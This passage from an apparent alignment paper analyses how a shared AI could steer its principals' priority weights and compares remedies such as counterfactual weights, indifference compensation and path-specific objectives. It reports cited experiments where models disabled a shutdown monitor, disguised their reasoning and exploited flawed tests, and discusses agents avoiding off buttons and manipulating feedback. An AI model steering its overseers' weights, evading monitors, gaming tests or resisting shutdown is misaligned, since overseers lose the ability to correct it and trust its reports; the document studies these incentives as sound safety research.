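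Models can influence their later objectives during training without choosing to. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". Training it on preferences between its own answers raised the share containing that word from 19% to nearly 100%.

### Several users, but no rival forecasts

Work on AI systems with several principals has mostly left out disagreement about facts. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) describes two people who each have an AI that is still learning what its owner wants. One AI may gain by poisoning the other person so that the other AI gets no feedback. This is a worked example with no experiment, and the two people don't share an AI.

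In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models that each served several users at once. The models had to choose between conflicting instructions, protect confidential information and arrange meetings. Conflict between users made most models less accurate, and Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 86% to 62%. GLM-5.3 was the best at arranging meetings and found a valid time in 80% of cases.

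Llama-3-70B often scheduled a meeting before asking everyone when they were free, and in one case it announced an agreement although a participant had said the time was impossible. The model probably lost track of who had said what, though these failures could look like favouritism because they benefit the people whose schedules are easiest to fit. Yang and colleagues set the users' priorities in advance, so no model could have gained anything by changing them.

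The order of instructions in a prompt can also produce apparent favouritism. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave language-model agents conflicting instructions in 1,080 scenarios. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the agents followed the first one 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and settings. When the instructions were in separate messages, they followed the first one 23% to 63% of the time. A model could therefore seem devoted to Alice only because her wishes always came first in a single message.

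### What a direct test would look like

Researchers could start by combining the two simulations. Suppose the lake has a firm patch and a slippery patch, and the agent learns over many attempts which is which. As before, one principal thinks no ice is slippery and wants goal 1, while the other thinks moves on any ice fail 20% of the time and wants goal 2. Dry paths of equal length lead to both goals.

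Suppose, with made-up values, that goal 1 is worth 10 and goal 2 is worth 1, the principals start with equal weights, and each principal loses 0.1 per move. Ignoring the walk to the goal, an own-forecast agent scores 5 if it sets off at once. If it first makes 13 moves back and forth on the firm patch, it raises the first principal's weight to 95% and scores about 8.2, although each principal loses 1.3. It should stay off the slippery patch, where one slip would permanently reduce the first principal's weight to zero. If the researchers swap the values of the goals, it should go to the slippery patch and keep moving until it slips. An agent with the Pareto objective gains nothing by pacing in either version.

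The two-instrument example could be used to test language models. The agent sees a maintenance log in which X has always shown red and Y has always shown green, along with Alice's and Bob's forecasts from the earlier example and the rule for updating their weights. The log does not affect the weights. The agent can read X, Y or neither before doing one principal's job, and each reading reduces both principals' payoffs by 1.

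| Version of the test | Best score with a reading | Score without one | What a steering agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's job is worth 10 and Bob's is worth 1 | 8 | 5 | Reads X |
| Bob's job is worth 10 and Alice's is worth 1 | 8 | 5 | Reads Y |
| Alice and Bob make the same forecasts | 4 | 5 | Reads neither |
| The weights stay equal whatever happens | 4 | 5 | Reads neither |

An agent that reads X in every version may just favor X, or tend to check things. But if it switches to Y when Bob's job becomes the valuable one, and stops reading when the weights can't change, its behavior is hard to explain except by steering. Testers should also vary the order of the names and instruments, given what Laddha and colleagues found.

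Tests should also include free readings, because Tafveez's models became much less willing to look when they had to pay. A steering agent would still choose whichever reading favours the principal with the more valuable job, so a choice between X and Y would be informative. Failing to read anything would be weaker evidence. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers for different kinds of user, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of information tasks, at 23.0% and 11.8%. Most agents would therefore appear to be avoiding answers simply because they seldom ask questions.

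Before drawing conclusions from a negative result, testers would need to check that the agent understood the rule. They could ask it in a separate conversation which reading would give Alice more weight, much as Choi and colleagues checked what their models thought the user meant. By the usual statistical standards, about 100 varied scenarios per version would probably be enough to detect a rise in how often the agent chooses X from 40% to 60%.

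The wording of the goal would matter most. One prompt could give the agent the own-forecast score and ask it to get as many points as possible, which would test whether it can work out that steering raises its score. Another could describe Alice and Bob's agreement and ask the agent to serve them both well. In Li's experiment, the explicit instruction changed the recommendations but the mild incentive changed none of them, so an agent could easily steer under the first prompt but not under the second. Testers could then train a model on the own-forecast score and give it the second prompt, to see whether it still steers when nobody mentions points.

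## What would remove the incentive, and at what cost?

An own-forecast AI steers because its choices change the priority weights, and the weights affect its score. Fixing the weights permanently would stop this, but it would also end the bets that Alice and Bob wanted. Researchers have proposed several ways to let an objective change without giving the AI a reason to control the change, and most can be adapted to priority weights.

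The two-instrument example can serve as a test. The AI knows that X will show red and Y will show green. It scores 5 if it takes no reading, 9 if it reads X, and 8 if reading X takes 1 from each principal. As before, the numbers for Alice and Bob are illustrations and don't come from the papers.

### Scoring the principals on a default

Suppose we tell an AI to maximise whatever reward function somebody writes and puts in an envelope an hour from now. The AI can write that function itself. Armstrong and colleagues instead tell the AI to maximise the reward function that somebody would have written if nobody had turned the AI on. The AI can still put its own function in the envelope, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the envelope would otherwise have held.

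For a shared AI, the same idea gives *counterfactual weights*. The designers choose a default policy $\pi_0$, such as "read X and stop", and weight the principals by how well they would have predicted what that policy observed. In an environment $\mu$, principal $j$'s weight is

$$\tilde w^j(\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,\hat w^j(h).$$

The AI doesn't have to follow the default. Its real actions don't appear in the formula, so it can't influence the weights.

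If the default is to read X, Alice's weight is 0.9 whether or not the AI reads anything, because the AI knows what X would have shown. Serving her scores 9 without a reading and 8 with one, so the AI doesn't read X. It also has no reason to order from a new supplier to prove Alice right, since the order can't change what would have happened under the default.

But the choice of default can now determine whom the AI serves. Suppose Bob's job is worth 2 instead of 1. If the default is to read X, serving Alice scores 9 and the AI serves her. If the default is to read Y, Alice's weight is 0.1, so serving her scores only 1. Serving Bob scores 1.8, so the AI serves him. Anyone who knows what the instruments show can therefore choose whom the AI serves by choosing the default. The weights stay equal if the default is to read both instruments or neither, and reading neither amounts to a fixed-weight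 objective.

A thorough default is harder to rig, and the AI doesn't have to carry it out. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later sells drinks to people wearing them. A robot that maximises its total reward gives everyone a wristband, because that leads to more sales. This can be fixed by rewarding the robot for selling to customers who would have had a wristband if it had checked everybody's identification. Checking everybody would be a poor policy, since the robot loses a point each time it asks. With the new reward, the robot never follows that policy, but it stops giving wristbands to people it thinks are too young.

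Choosing inaction as the default has a different drawback. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* considers an AI that judges outcomes by the preferences people would have had without it. Such an AI gives up helping people improve their preferences, and it can still influence them in ways they don't want. If Alice and Bob's default were inaction, the weights would reflect only evidence that would have turned up without the AI. An AI that could run a much better test would get no credit for it.

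Counterfactual weights don't stop the AI from making its principals worse off to settle bets. If the default includes looking at the cake and the AI doesn't know the colour, it will let each principal lose up to 7 to find out. If it already knows the colour, it can settle the bet without looking.

The AI also has to estimate what would have happened under the default. Everitt and colleagues say it can learn to do this if the relevant causes are stable and work the same way in the real world and under the default. That is plausible for an instrument on a wall, but much less so for a firm's suppliers after a year in which the AI has done things the default would not have done. They also warn that such an agent may ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under the default. Alice gains nothing if she correctly predicts something that came to light only because of the route the AI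 actually took.

If the same training rewards a learned AI for its score and shapes its estimate of what X would have shown, the AI can raise its score by estimating red. Bob could then lose influence because of a reading that nobody took. To prevent this, designers would need to train the estimator separately, for accuracy alone, and sometimes actually follow the default to check its estimates.

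### Cancelling the gain

Armstrong proposed a different remedy, which leaves the weights free to move but compensates the AI so that it expects neither gain nor loss from the move. When its objective changes from $u$ to $v$, the agent starts to maximise

$$v-\mathbb{E}(v\mid\text{change})+\mathbb{E}(u\mid\text{no change}).$$

The second term subtracts what the agent expects to get from its new objective, and the third adds what it would have expected to get from the old one. Both are constants by the time the agent acts on $v$, so they don't distort its choices. Armstrong proved that the agent pursues $u$ alone before the change and $v$ alone afterwards, and gains nothing by causing or preventing the change.

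In the two-instrument example, $u$ weights Alice and Bob equally and $v$ uses the weights after the reading. If reading an instrument takes nothing from either principal, X scores 9 − 9 + 5 = 5 and Y scores 1 − 1 + 5 = 5. If reading X takes 1 from each, it scores 8 − 8 + 4 = 4. The AI won't accept a loss either to read X or to avoid reading Y.

The robot won't accept a loss to look at the cake either, because looking now scores 27 − 27 + 20 = 20, the same as sharing the cake without looking. If it happens to see the colour, it still gives the whole cake to the winner. But it no longer has a reason to look, even though both principals wanted it to.

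Worse, the robot plans as though its present weights will last. Suppose that cutting the cake in half now saves a crumb worth 0.01 to Alice and 0.01 to Bob. The robot cuts it because 20.01 is more than 20. This destroys a bet from which Alice and Bob each expected 27. Armstrong acknowledges that his agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, and says that indifference requires this.

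An indifferent AI also has no motive to protect the machinery that updates its weights. It may let the log of readings decay, or build a helper that never updates at all. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that the agent doesn't care about the compensation, since deleting it changes nothing in expectation. They suggest cancelling slightly less than the full value of the new objective, so that the agent has a small reason to keep the arrangement. For Alice and Bob, this brings back a small incentive to steer. If the compensation cancels only 99% of the new value, reading X scores 5.09 and reading Y scores 5.01.

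The designer must decide when to measure what the AI would otherwise have got. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines this choice for AI systems that people can switch off. In a naive scheme, an AI that reaches the off button receives the reward it would have expected from that point on. It may still take a route that avoids the button, because reaching the button can itself leave it worse off. The paper suggests giving the AI the reward it would have got by avoiding shutdown altogether.

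Both choices have a drawback for Alice and Bob. If the AI measures from the moment it has read X, reading X scores 4 because of the harm it does, and the AI will try to avoid it even if both principals have ordered it. If the compensation also makes up for that harm, reading X scores 5, the same as not reading it, so the AI has no reason to avoid a pointless reading that harms them both.

The compensation also has to be accurate. If a neural network estimates that the AI will get 8.5 after red on X, but it will really get 9, reading X scores 5.5. The AI would then accept a loss of nearly 0.5 to each principal.

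A cruder correction adjusts the weights so that their average can't move, but this can make a weight negative. Suppose the AI is 90% sure that X will show red. Reading X would raise Alice's average weight from 0.5 to 0.82, so the correction subtracts 0.32 from her weight whatever X shows. Her weight is then 0.58 if X shows red and −0.22 if it shows green. When her weight is negative, the AI gains by making her worse off. Armstrong and colleagues describe a general method of this kind and show that it can produce objectives that no ordinary mixture of the original ones would give.

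### A recent proposal for trained agents

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a design for "corrigible" AI agents, meaning agents that don't resist changes to their goals. Every action comes in two versions, one that refuses any change to the agent's goal and one that accepts it. Both versions earn the total reward that the agent predicts for the refusing version, and accepting earns a small bonus. The agent receives all of this as soon as it picks an action, and it doesn't plan for later rewards. It therefore has no reason to block a change. It also has no reason to provoke one, because it gets the bonus whether or not a change is offered.

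We can treat a shift in the priority weights as a change of goal. With a bonus of 0.1, reading neither instrument scores 5.1, and reading X scores 5.1 if it carries no penalty and 4.1 if it does, so the AI doesn't steer. It also doesn't look at the cake at a loss, because it values the look as it would if the weights were going to stay equal. The design therefore has the same main drawback as compensation.

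Hudson's results apply only to goals that don't themselves place a value on which goal the agent has. The own-forecast objective fails this condition because its score depends directly on the final weights. A designer would instead have to start from the utilities summed using the current weights, and recalculate the sum after each change.

Hudson's method suits learned systems better than most methods do, because a standard training set-up already includes a network that predicts future reward. Hudson also tried it with prompts alone, giving three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. A monitor would shut the models down if their reasoning revealed a plan to exploit those flaws. When the prompt told them to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time on average. When the prompt described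 the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1% of the time. Attempts to disguise their reasoning also fell from 17% to 0.1%, though the models still cheated on about nine tasks in ten.

This is encouraging evidence that models can follow such a goal when someone explains it to them. But these models had a reason to prevent a change, whereas a steering AI has a reason to cause one. Hudson expects applying the method in training to make the behaviour more robust, but the prompt experiment did not test this.

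### Cutting the path from actions to weights

A *causal influence diagram* shows an agent's decisions, the things they affect and the agent's score, with arrows from causes to effects. In the two-instrument example, two routes lead from "read X" to the score. One runs through the hour the reading takes and what Alice and Bob lose as a result, and the other runs through the red reading and the weights. An agent can have a reason to control something only if a route runs from its decision through that thing to its score. Everitt and colleagues point out that a diagram can prove that an incentive is absent but never that one is present, because an arrow only shows that an effect is possible.

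Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, train agents on the effects that travel along permitted routes only. The real world still contains the other routes, but the score ignores them. For a shared AI, an action $a$ would score

$$\hat w^1(\bar a)\,U^1(a)+\hat w^2(\bar a)\,U^2(a),$$

where $\bar a$ is a default action. The utilities come from what the AI does, while the weights come from what it would have observed by doing $\bar a$.

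If the default is to read nothing, the AI scores 5 for reading X when the reading has no penalty and 4 when it has a one-point penalty. If the default is to read X, the AI scores 9 without reading it and 8 if it reads X with the penalty, the same scores as with counterfactual weights. Farquhar and colleagues treat counterfactual rewards as a special case of their method.

They also suggest a simpler option, which is to hold the protected quantity at its present value while the agent plans, and update it afterwards if it changes. In their example, an agent is on its way to an ice cream, and a person is blocking the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in, takes the short path and gets a reward of 10. An agent that plans as though the person will stay put takes the long way round and gets a reward of 1, but it does use the short path if the person falls in for some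 other reason.

A shared AI of this kind wouldn't read X to help Alice, but it would give her more weight if somebody else read X, so it is more responsive than an AI with a fixed-weight objective. It must also plan as though its later actions will follow its present weights. Otherwise, it would avoid looking at the cake because it would expect to act on the wrong weights afterward. Even then, it won't accept any loss in order to look, so it will cut the cake before looking if that saves even a crumb.

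The method needs a causal model that separates the routes. A late delivery leaves Alice and Bob without paper and also changes their weights. The calculation has to keep the missing paper but use the weights they would have had under the default, and no experiment can show both at once. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify these effects, so the designer has to add assumptions. These are easier to justify in a simulator than in a real office.

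Removing the incentive also doesn't remove the effect. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a system that recommends articles to users, who become more interested in whatever they see. Their method slowed the drift in users' tastes but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The method didn't meaningfully reduce accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. The same would happen with priority weights. An AI with no interest in who wins might read X every morning because it hangs beside the door, and Alice would gain priority weight every time it showed red.

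### Letting somebody else choose the evidence

Bob could reasonably object to a habit like that, even if the AI gained nothing from it. The natural answer is to take the choice of evidence away from the AI and give it to an independent party, who would decide before work starts which questions count, who takes the readings and when they stop. Farquhar and colleagues mention a similar division of roles in law, where judges may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

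Suppose the independent party tosses a coin to choose the instrument, and the AI has to pick a job before it learns the result. Alice's weight will be 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, so serving her scores 5 on average. The AI's own readings don't count, so if it reads X anyway and each principal loses 1, its average score falls to 4.

Fixing the number of readings also reduces the incentive. In the earlier example with the 50–50 gauge, an AI that could stop as soon as Alice was ahead scored about 5.8. If the independent party always takes all six readings, the AI scores about 5.1. However, the party wastes some effort on readings that can no longer change the AI's choice of job.

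In Armstrong and O'Rourke's random-check version of the concert example, a person checks the identification of 1% of customers, and the robot's reward for drinks depends only on those customers. The robot can't tell who has been checked, so it has to treat everyone properly. An auditor of a shared AI could likewise take readings on one job in a hundred and score the AI only on those jobs. This fails if the AI can tell which jobs won't be audited, because nothing it does on them affects its score.

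An independent party may also want advice on which tests to run, and its adviser may have an interest in the answer. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) shows that a forecaster rewarded for accuracy has a reason to push people towards actions with predictable results. Making several forecasters compete, so that one's gain is another's loss, removes this incentive. Alice and Bob already compete this way, since their weights always add up to 1, but that doesn't stop the AI from steering, because it chooses what to observe and its score isn't part of their contest.

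The hardest requirement to meet is that the AI must not influence the events that count toward the weights. An AI that handles a firm's orders affects deliveries, prices and what colleagues decide to do. The weather and sealed records from before the AI started work can still be used, but a more capable AI with wider duties leaves fewer such events. If only one or two are left and Alice and Bob disagree only mildly, the weights may never move far enough to change what the AI does.

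The events that remain may also be the wrong ones to judge by. Alice and Bob might agree about the weather and disagree only about suppliers, so the weather wouldn't show whose beliefs are more accurate. Or Alice might forecast the weather very well but judge suppliers poorly, and still gain influence over the firm's orders because of her forecasts.

Separation also does not completely stop the AI from sacrificing value to settle bets. If someone will announce the cake's colour at noon, the AI may wait for the announcement and let the cake go stale, as long as each principal loses less than 7.

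### Planning with the mixture forecast

An exact Pareto objective needs none of these additions, because an AI that plans with the mixture forecast can't expect its actions to change the weights on average. The drawback is that the AI follows this forecast even when it has better information, so it may hang the washing outside when it has good reason to expect rain. It also uses resources to settle bets, although a no-betting test could rule out some of those.

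The AI therefore has to plan with a forecast that it may know is wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) develops the general approach. The designer builds a model of a world that deliberately differs from the real one, and the agent works out the best action in the model world and performs it in the real one. One of the paper's designs lets people improve the agent's reward function through an input terminal while suppressing the agent's incentive to manipulate them.

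Ordinary trial-and-error training would not produce such an agent. If X shows red in every real episode, the AI will learn that reading X is rewarded. Designers could instead base the training on the hidden coin from the proof. They would run half the practice episodes in a simulator that follows Alice's beliefs and score them with her utility, then run the other half in a simulator that follows Bob's beliefs and score them with his. They would not tell the AI which simulator it was in. The policy that does best in this training also maximises the Pareto objective, and nobody has to calculate a weight.

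This needs a simulator of everything each principal believes about the AI's work, which is far more than people usually write down. A language model would also already have its own knowledge of the world. Training might teach it not to rely on its knowledge of X and Y, but it could fall back on that knowledge when it encountered an instrument that neither simulator contained.

### How the remedies compare

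A designer can add a check to any of these remedies. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* proposes allowing a policy only if every reward function that the person might come to have ranks it at least as high as inaction. We can apply the same test to Alice's and Bob's utilities. Reading X at a loss and then serving Alice leaves Bob at −1, when inaction would leave him at 0, so the check rejects it. But if Alice's job also brought Bob 2, he would end up at 1, and the check would allow the pointless reading. The check can also be too strict, since inaction may be the only policy it allows if people's interests conflict enough.

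In the table, "yes" means the AI gains nothing from the behaviour when the remedy works exactly as intended, though it may still shift the weights by accident. "Costly bet-settling" means making the principals worse off to get an observation whose only use is to settle a bet between them.

| Remedy | Stops steering by causing events? | Stops steering by choosing tests? | Stops costly bet-settling? |
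|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it settles no bets at all |
| Counterfactual weights | Yes | Yes, though whoever picks the default may pick the winner | Only if the default gathers no evidence on the bet |
| Compensation | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the AI also stops seeking bets that both principals want |
| Hudson's transformation, applied to the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the same loss |
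| Weights held at present values during planning | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the same loss |
| Independent choice of evidence | Yes, if only events beyond the AI's influence count | Yes, if the AI can't influence whoever chooses | Partly: the AI may delay its work to wait for a result |
| Mixture forecast | Yes | Yes | No |
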